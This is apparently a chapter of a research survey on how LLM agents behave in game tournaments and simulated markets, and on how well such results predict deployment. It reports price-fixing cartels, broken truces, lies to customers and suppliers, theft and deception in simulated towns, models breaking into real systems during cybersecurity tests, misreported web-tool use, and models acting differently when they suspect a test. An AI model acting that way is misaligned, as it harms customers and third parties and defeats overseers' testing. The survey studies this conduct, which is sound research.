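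## Changing the rules while keeping the agents, 2025 and 2026

The Concordia Contest tested agents with new partners and in new situations. Researchers can also keep the agents and change only the rules, which was hard with older programs because each suited a single game. Even ATTac-2000 needed a code change before it could play under the travel contest's 2001 rules.

A language model can play under any rules that someone can describe to it, so a researcher can give the same model the same goal under two sets of rules and compare the results. The comparison is imperfect because new rules need a new prompt, and models can react to wording. A model may also know a famous game from its training. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) called the moves A0 and A1 and never named the game, but in one published answer a model still identified it as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma."

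### Four dilemmas and six models

CoopEval compares several cooperation mechanisms, which are additions to a game that can make cooperation pay for selfish players. It tests them in four games:

- **The Prisoner's Dilemma**, with lower payoffs than Axelrod's. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
- **A public goods game** for three players. Each keeps a point or puts it in a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. A player gets back only half of each point it contributes.
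- **The Traveler's Dilemma**, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2 and the other gets that same price minus 2. Undercutting a rival's 5 with a 4 therefore earns 6 points instead of 5, and the same logic drives both prices down to 2.
- **A trust game**, in which an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. If the investor pays and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor nothing.

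The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues prompted each player to maximise its own points. They ran almost every possible match-up three times, which required more than 50,000 decisions.

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues found the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a newer set of models.

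### How each mechanism changes the incentives

**Repetition** lets players respond to what their partner did before. Always cooperating with the unforgiving strategy Grim earns an average of 2 ÷ (1 − *w*) points, where *w* is again the chance of another round, while defecting from the start earns 3 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*). Cooperating earns at least as much if *w* is 1/2 or more. CoopEval set *w* to 0.8, so cooperating earns 10 points and defecting earns 7.

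**Reputation** gives players a new partner every round but shows them the partner's record. The same arithmetic applies if future partners punish a cheater as reliably as the victim would, but they have to know who deserves punishment. If Ana cheats Ben and Carla then defects against Ana as punishment, Carla's defection looks like cheating to anyone who doesn't know that Ana cheated Ben. CoopEval therefore tested a simple version, which showed a partner's last three rounds, and a detailed version, which added the recent histories of the players that partner had met.

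**Mediation** lets players hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player's points are then as follows:

| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

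Delegating is never worse than either alternative and is sometimes better, so it is weakly dominant.

**Contracts** let players agree to payments that depend on their moves. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator *t* points. The defector then earns 3 − *t* instead of 3, and the cooperator earns *t* instead of 0. If *t* is greater than 1, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. With a payment of 2, for example, a cooperator always gets 2 points and a defector always gets 1.

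Tewolde and colleagues had each model propose a mediator or contract. All the players voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the one with the most votes went into the game. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

All four mechanisms can provably support full cooperation in equilibrium, though the strongest form of the result for reputation requires the detailed records. Worse equilibria are still possible, because players who expect everyone else to defect and reject every contract have no reason to behave differently. Non-binding talk before a one-round game doesn't make cooperation an equilibrium, because defecting still earns more whatever anyone has announced.

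### What the models did

The table converts the published average scores into percentages, where 0 is the score if everyone defects and 100 the score if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | All four games | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, simple | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | Not tested |
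| Reputation, detailed | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, these percentages are also the rates of cooperation. In the trust game, they measure only how often the investor paid, because the two players' combined score is the same whether or not the partner shares.

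Contracts did best overall, and their advantage was largest in the public goods game. In that game, players who can only retaliate must defect to punish a free-rider, which also hurts the third player, whereas a contract penalizes only the free-rider.

One player can do badly even when the average score is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes too nice when others defected.

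Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Most groups needed only one good proposal, because the agents usually voted for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant.

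### Why reputation did badly

With either kind of record, models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. Such punishment would have encouraged cooperation if models had also rewarded good behaviour, but they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good record brought little benefit.

The detailed records produced less cooperation than the simple ones. In further tests with the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation also tended to be higher when the records were shorter and when another round was less likely, even though a reputation should matter less when fewer rounds are expected. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handled long histories badly. The detailed record listed matches nested within other matches, so a short summary of each player's conduct might have worked better.

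A few unreliable players can also do more damage under reputation than under repetition. When agents keep the same partners, GPT-4o's random defections affect only its own matches. When partners change, the agents it defected against may retaliate and then look untrustworthy to their next partners.

### Selection among the models

Tewolde and colleagues then used replicator dynamics to simulate users switching to the models that scored best. Without a mechanism, the little cooperation there was disappeared, because other models exploited GPT-4o, which cooperated most. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, cooperation rose to almost 100 percent. Models that used these mechanisms well outscored those that didn't, including GPT-4o, which therefore became rare.

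Selection therefore helped when the rules already rewarded cooperation. But the simulation could only choose among six existing models, and García and van Veelen found that new strategies could break down cooperation in the repeated game. Nobody submitted an agent designed to exploit a badly written contract. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation, because its scores don't come from fixed match-ups, so we don't know whether reputation would have worked with the weaker models removed.

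Kundu and colleagues tested a simpler mechanism, which gives each player a score for how similar the other player is to it. Suppose a model assumes that the other player will make the same choice with a probability equal to the score, *p*, and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns an average of 2*p* points and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when *p* exceeds one half. Six of nine models went from never cooperating at a score of 0 to always cooperating once the score reached about 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.

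The score does not force the other player to do anything, so a defector with a high score still gets 3 points from a partner who trusts it. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, so anyone who could fake a high score could exploit them.

### One market under five rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the traders and their instructions the same and changed the trading rules. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period. The best outcome is three trades with a total profit of 120, almost all of it from the first two.

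The five sets of rules were:

- **Call market:** everyone submits a sealed price, and the organiser matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.
- **Continuous double auction:** traders arrive one at a time in random order, and each accepts an existing offer, makes a new one or passes.
- **Posted offers:** sellers name prices, and each buyer picks one seller or passes.
- **Posted bids:** buyers name prices, and each seller picks one buyer or passes.
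- **Bargaining:** the organiser pairs buyers and sellers at random, and a pair trades if the buyer's proposal is at least as high as the seller's.

Chupilkin ran ten markets of five periods for each combination of model and rules. Each market had eight traders, all running on the same model. The table shows how efficient the markets were.

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
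|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
| Posted offers | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Posted bids | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

The models' ranking depends on the rules. Gemini was the best in the call market and the worst by far in the double auction, where Claude beat it by 46 points. In bargaining, Gemini was 48 points ahead of Claude.

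Some of the differences in efficiency between rules have little to do with the models. Bargaining would have averaged only 84 percent efficiency even if every randomly chosen pair that could gain from a trade had made one, because random pairing often puts a strong buyer with a weak seller. Gemini's 81 percent was close to the most that these rules allow. In the call market, the organiser matches buyers with sellers, so traders need only submit reasonable prices.

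The double auction had 2.42 trades per period, nearly as many as the call market's 2.55, but its efficiency was much lower. The two best trades would have produced 96 percent of the maximum profit, so the wrong traders must often have traded with each other. Each trader had only one turn per period, so this result is weak evidence against ordinary double auctions, such as the one at Santa Fe, where traders could keep revising their offers.

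The posted-price markets had only about 1.5 trades per period. Everyone on the choosing side picked at the same time, so several buyers could pick the same cheap seller and all but one would miss out. Most of the profit went to the side that did not set the prices. Buyers received 84 percent of it when sellers named the prices and 14 percent when buyers did.

Chupilkin acknowledges that the experiment used one small set of values and costs. It also had no markets that mixed different models, where a Gemini trader might have done better or worse than among copies of itself.

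### Choosing a group with sanctions

The call market works without punishment, but other rules let players decide whether to punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose between a group whose members could punish and one whose members could not.

Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round they chose a group and then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to its pot, which grew by 60 percent before the members split it equally. Members of the sanctioning group could also spend up to 20 further tokens on each other. Each token spent either rewarded another member with one token or punished them by taking away three. An agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed all 20 tokens and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed.

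| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-riders | Punishments per reward | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
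| o3-mini, medium (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low (reasoning) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Free-riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer. The models without built-in reasoning contributed more and never free-rode. In an earlier experiment with people, participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the end about 93 percent of them chose the sanctioning group. These participants punished 1.66 times for every reward, while all the models rewarded more than they punished.

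Rewards here leave the group's total unchanged, since one member loses the token that another gains, but each punishment destroys four tokens. GPT-4o contributed less than Llama but earned the most because it never punished. Llama's contributions should have brought it about 51 tokens a round, so punishment seems to have reduced each agent's earnings by about 4.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate less. The evidence is suggestive, but all of their reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they ran o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting only once each. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash defected with or without reasoning. CoopEval told models to maximise their points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no explicit goal, which older models may have treated as an invitation to be helpful.

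Agents in the sanctioning group still faced the second-order free-riding problem from Axelrod's norms game, since any agent that punished or rewarded another lowered its own payoff. They also got new labels every round, so none of them could build a reputation as an enforcer.

### Fines for dividing a market

An organiser can avoid that problem by doing the punishing itself. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tried this against collusion in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

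Two firms sell the same two products. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the lower-cost product is different for each firm. In the earlier study that this experiment replicates, the price of each product was $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it for sale. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other, both prices are about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its lower-cost product, it can produce 60 units, sell them at $70 and earn $1,800. Dividing the market this way earns each firm about $356 more a round and costs customers about $7 more per unit.

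Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a ban on it. In the third, a program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion and applied a published series of penalties, starting with a warning and then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit. Persistent offenders could also be suspended from the market.

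Their condition for deterrence is

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *S* is its expected cost and Δ*π* is the gain from colluding. In the example above, a 35 percent fine costs a colluding firm $630, so it outweighs the $356 gain if the firm expects a fine at least 56 percent of the time. A 100 percent fine needs a chance of only 20 percent.

They graded each run from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion:

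| Condition | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Published penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The penalties reduced the average grade for all six combinations of models tested. The written ban did little, and two copies of GPT-5 mini colluded more with it than without it. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, that designers should rely on monitoring and sanctions because capable agents may ignore written principles when doing so benefits them. The results fit that argument, at least for these models and this ban.

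The firms did not always obey, even though they knew the penalties. The program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. It also sent the firms a notice every round explaining their status and how to recover from a penalty. No condition had notices without fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices.

A bigger problem is that the grades use the same two measures that could trigger penalties: how much each firm specialised and how concentrated the sales of each product were. The firms clearly changed the behaviour being monitored, but the published results don't include prices, so they don't show how much customers gained. The firms' total profits were 16 percent lower than with no rules, but part of that drop was the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay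 just below fixed thresholds. They chose the penalties through trial runs and then tested them on new runs, which is more careful than raising a storage charge in the middle of a contest, but no outside entrants looked for loopholes.

### Who would enforce the rules, and who would pay

Enforcement by players needs no central authority, but it depends on players meeting again and recognising who cheated. Repetition, which relies on this kind of enforcement, did very well once selection had removed the weaker models. Enforcement built into the rules can work between strangers in a single round, but someone has to run it. In these experiments, the researchers' software carried out every contract perfectly and at no charge. A real operator would have to observe what each agent did, collect money from those who owed it and deal with disputes.

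Players might pay for contracts themselves if they all benefit. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts raised the average score from 1.10 to 1.84 points, so strangers who meet once should be willing to pay up to about 0.75 points each. Players who expect to meet again already average 1.77 points through repetition, so having contracts instead would gain them only 0.07. After selection, the advantage almost disappears. Contracts are therefore most useful between strangers, but collecting payment from a stranger who may not come back is also harder.

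Colluding firms would not pay for a program that fines them. If they could choose where to sell, they would have reason to leave any marketplace that used one, just as traders left expensive markets in the market-design game. The marketplace might not want to enforce the rules either, especially if it earns a share of sales and collusion raises the value of those sales. An enforcer that kept the fines would gain by reporting offences that hadn't happened. A public authority with a fixed budget and power over every marketplace would avoid both incentives, but taxpayers would have to fund it.

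The same tools could enforce a cartel. Two firms could sign a contract that penalises whichever produces more, and both would gain at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can be harmful when it ignores other people's interests. A vote among the players, which worked well for choosing contracts in CoopEval, does not protect customers who can't vote.

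Changing what agents can see may be easier than fining them. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents bid for shares of a resource and explained in the prompt how they would all gain by bidding less. The agents came close to the best joint result when they could see each other's bids, but not when they saw only the total. A marketplace could try to discourage collusion in the same way, by publishing only the firms' total output. This would achieve nothing with only two firms, because each could subtract its own output from the total.

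## What tournaments can forecast about societies of deployed agents

All the mechanisms in the previous section worked in games that researchers had built. External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the setting in which someone found it. To predict from a tournament what large numbers of deployed AI agents will do, one needs an argument roughly like this:

1. The entrants resemble the agents that people will deploy.
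2. Their goals and payoffs resemble the real ones.
3. The real rules are as closed as the game's, and someone enforces them as reliably.
4. Agents act the same way when they can tell that they are in a game.
5. The result will outlast the next generation of models.
6. Therefore, deployed agents will do what the entrants did.

None of the five premises holds without qualification, but some uses of a tournament need very few of them.

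### Copies and mixed company

Axelrod's entrants were programs used only in his tournaments, whereas many contests now enter the same models that companies sell, so the entrants are more like deployed agents. A bigger problem is that the mix of agents may differ. A tournament with one entry per team has a varied field, but a few models may run most deployed agents, which will then often meet copies of themselves.

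*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared single-model and mixed-model groups of agents in five simulated towns, built by the company Emergence AI, over 15 days. Each town had ten agents, with the same roles, resources and written rules. In four towns, all ten agents ran on the same model. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Gemini agents and three Grok agents. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software let agents do these things. Agents died if they ran out of energy.

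| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The Grok town died out within four days, after 180 crimes by the count in Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. A forecast based on that town's violation rate would have been about 105 violations by the Grok agents in the mixed town, but they committed ten, nine of them by a single agent. A forecast of survival would also have been wrong. All the Claude and Gemini agents survived in their own towns and none of the others did, which suggests five survivors in the mixed town, but there were three.

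Akkil and colleagues think agents adapted to the norms of those around them, but there are other possible explanations. In a town of ten Grok agents, one attack may have provoked the next, and the town's rate covers only a few violent days. The figures come from one representative run per town, although repeat runs showed the same overall pattern. The study also used cheaper models instead of each company's best. Even so, a tenfold difference is a good reason not to predict behaviour in a mixed population from a test among copies of one model.

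Copies of the same model also behaved differently. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, and the third committed three. Knowing which models will dominate a market is therefore not enough to predict what each agent will do.

### What the score leaves out

Some deployed agents have almost the same goal as a tournament entrant. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Its prompt contained an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

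The payoffs that deployed agents face are harder to copy in a tournament. Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs, has models run vending machine businesses, which compete with each other in the Arena version. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, while Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

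TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. At one point it identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar schemes. A real firm that did this would risk prosecution and losing customers it had not refunded. A contest that leaves out such losses shows how agents behave when misconduct is profitable, but misconduct may be much less profitable outside the contest.

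People also want things that a tournament doesn't score. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, using instructions based on a short interview with each. One employee wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Another asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. A third let her agent buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. None of these requests would help an entrant whose score depended only on price.

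The same experiment casts doubt on using replicator dynamics to predict which agents people will switch to. Anthropic ran four versions of its market, and in two of them some employees had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The weaker agents got worse prices, but employees rated both models' deals equally fair. Of the 28 employees who had each model once across these two versions, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. If people can hardly tell which agent serves them better, the better one will spread more slowly than the simulations assume.

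### Rules with holes in them

A tournament's software makes most forbidden moves impossible, and some real institutions can work the same way. In Emergence World, agents could vote only at the town hall, because the software blocked voting everywhere else, whatever reason an agent gave. An online marketplace can similarly block payments made through it.

But software enforces only the limits that are set up correctly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Each prompt described a fictional exercise, asked the model to find secret information on a target machine, and said there was no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the models with internet access, and the prompts didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

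Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional target's. These were tests of single agents, but tournament organisers could easily make the same mistake of letting agents reach real systems.

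Explicit rules greatly changed how Opus 4.7 behaved. When Anthropic replayed parts of its transcript, it acted against the real company in about 69 percent of replays. Adding a registration record showing a long-established business left the figure at 67 percent. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 percent, and the remaining activity was mostly limited to reading. A firm prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The written ban on collusion in the Cournot market had much less effect, perhaps because an agent can more easily tell whether it has entered a forbidden computer than whether it has colluded.

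### Famous games and recognisable tests

The training data of language models probably includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that cooperates because its training data covered the game and the success of Tit for Tat might behave differently in a dispute over late deliveries with the same incentives.

Familiarity seems to be only part of the explanation. Pal and colleagues avoided wording reminiscent of the game's usual presentation, and their five models still did well in many of the tests. The best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test also understood the code of classic strategies almost as well without the familiar names.

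The story around a game can still change the result, and deployed agents will face different stories in different jobs. With all four of Zúñiga Bolívar's newer models, aggressive players took over more often when the prompt disguised the game as a real situation than when it described the game directly. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) surveys earlier studies in which context affected models' strategic choices, and *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites others in which the story mattered although the payoffs were identical. Those studies used models that are now old, but the newer results agree with them.

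Models are also good at recognising tests in general. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of those from real ChatGPT conversations. The study did not include tournaments, but a prompt with listed payoffs and numbered rounds is probably just as easy to recognise as a test.

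A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think of it as a test while taking it. Even in tests meant to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in only 26.8 percent of transcripts. A model that does suspect a test may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

An agent that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in deployment. For example, a slide from Andon Labs' conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026) shows Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway." An organiser therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that agents always behave better, or always worse, in a game.

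The Claude incidents are weaker evidence than they first seemed that agents act differently when they think they are in a game. In July 2026, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It withdrew that reading in September, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. When it replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it knew was real, apparently assuming it had permission.

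These results give some support to the premise that agents act the same way in and out of a game, but for a worrying reason. A model that reasons its way to the false conclusion that a real system is simulated may act there as it would in a simulation.

### One model later

Knight and colleagues could rerun Axelrod's second tournament because its code had survived for more than four decades. Language models are harder to preserve because companies retire them, and Chupilkin warns that changes to a model or the systems that run it may make exact results impossible to reproduce.

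Andon Labs' tests show how quickly a finding can go out of date. In late May 2026, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used deceptive and power-seeking tactics, such as forming price cartels, lying about refunds and using control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Less than two weeks later, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the deception and power-seeking had returned. Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a rival quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it. In the Arena, it was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion.

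Price-fixing appeared in all of these models, so the broad finding held even though the details changed. Williams and colleagues found a similar mix of change and stability in ordinary use of ChatGPT. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while the other nine changed less. Across all 20, their method did not clearly beat a forecast of no change.

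### Simulated shops and real ones

Few researchers have tested agents both in a game and in the real setting it represents, but Andon Labs has done so with vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines run by six language models, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. Simulations had suggested that models could run such businesses well. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that they did worse in practice, and quotes Andon Labs' Petersson as saying that models behave "very differently in real life compared to in simulation."

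Anthropic's office shop also nearly succeeded but failed in ways the company found curious. Results from these early models are weak evidence of how today's models would do. The shop's results also can't confirm the cartels seen in the Arena, because the shop has no rival agent to collude with.

Project Deal allows a closer comparison with the negotiation contests. In the one version of the market whose deals Anthropic carried out, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and employees then brought in the goods. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* had found that stronger models take more from weaker opponents, and the same happened in Project Deal. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12.

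The MIT contest's finding that dominant prompts were associated with better prices in the chair negotiation held up less well in Project Deal. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining there got about $6 more, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for it didn't pay significantly less.

The difference may arise because the small model in the MIT contest had to rely on its prompt, while the agents in Project Deal could draw on everything they had learned. With only 69 participants, Anthropic could also have missed a modest effect. Everyone had Opus in the version with real exchanges, so the comparison between the two models relies on deals that nobody carried out and is not a full test with real stakes.

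### Four uses of a tournament

**Finding a flaw in a rule** requires very little external validity. One entrant that gets around the rule is enough, even if it is untypical or knew it was in a game, as long as the real rule has the same gap. The day-0 rush would have exposed a fault in the suppliers' pricing formula even if only one team had noticed it. But if nobody finds a flaw, that doesn't prove the rule has none.

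A comparison of two rules is valid only if the game's unrealistic features affect behaviour under both rules about equally. If recognising a test makes agents 10 percentage points more cooperative under both rules, the difference between the rules stays the same. The comparison fails if one rule makes the test easier to recognise, or if the result would reverse with a different model.

With all four models, Chupilkin's call market was more efficient than posted offers, by 9 to 32 percentage points. It beat the continuous double auction with only three of them, so a designer should trust the comparison with posted offers more. Chupilkin presents the results as evidence that rules matter and warns against treating the numbers as stable measurements.

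**Ranking agents** also requires realistic opponents, because rankings depend on them and can reverse when the exchange rules change. It requires measuring the relevant behavior, too. In Akkil and colleagues' towns, Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but had the most confirmed cases of deception. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

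Even that ranking depends on whether one counts total cases or cases per agent-day. Ten Claude agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days. The Grok agents had four confirmed cases in at most 40 agent-days, so the two rates were about the same.

**Forecasting how often something will happen** requires all five premises, plus a realistic sample of situations. Anthropic's assessment shows how much the sample matters. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 31 percent for Opus 5. But when Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which it thought internet access was possible, it found only six runs with such break-ins.

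Both figures can be correct. The simulation gave models a task they could not complete within its limits, while an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Probably few of the 141,000 transcripts combined an open connection with that much temptation. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its simulation arise in deployment, so the 82 percent can't be used as a forecast.

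A small number of runs also limits what a tournament can forecast. Andon Labs reports that in its other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Even if those simulations were perfectly realistic, with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 43 and 95 percent. Rare events are even harder to forecast. If one deal in 10,000 is fraudulent, a contest with 1,000 deals has a 90 percent chance of containing no fraud, while a marketplace that handles a million deals a day would have about 100 frauds daily.

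Williams and colleagues carefully forecast how often new models would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, had a new model write another, and counted how often it misbehaved. After the model's release, they measured its behaviour in real conversations the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked.

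No one in this field has checked a tournament's predicted rates against deployment this way. The operator of a marketplace for AI agents could adapt the method by replaying logged negotiations with a new model on one side. But Williams and colleagues simulated only the next reply. In a negotiation, the other agent will respond to that reply, and its owner may later change its instructions, so the old log soon stops being a guide.

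### What outsiders find

Defenders of tournaments can reply that the point is for outside entrants to find what designers miss, not to forecast frequencies. Past results support them. Entrants found the day-0 rush within weeks, teams won Prisoner's Dilemma contests by sacrificing most of their members, and Inject+Voss got an opponent to reveal its best offer in a single message. Even careful experts overlook things. Anthropic, for example, admits that its pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted limits.

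Simple arithmetic supports the defenders. If each designer or outside team has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in a set of rules, five designers working independently have about a 10 percent chance of finding it, while 75 outside teams have a 78 percent chance.

This advantage depends on the outsiders having different ideas. If all 75 teams ask the same three language models to look for loopholes, they may do little better than three searchers, whose combined chance would be 6 percent. Organisers who want variety may therefore need to recruit people who work in different ways, or reward new exploits separately from high scores.

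The reply is strong about finding flaws, but it gives no reason to trust a frequency forecast. Prizes attract people who want to win, and a real market may offer them far more money and time. A tournament can also make its own forecast wrong. A prediction of heavy early buying in later years, based on the supply-chain contests of 2003 and 2004, would have been wrong because the organisers learned from those contests and changed the rules.
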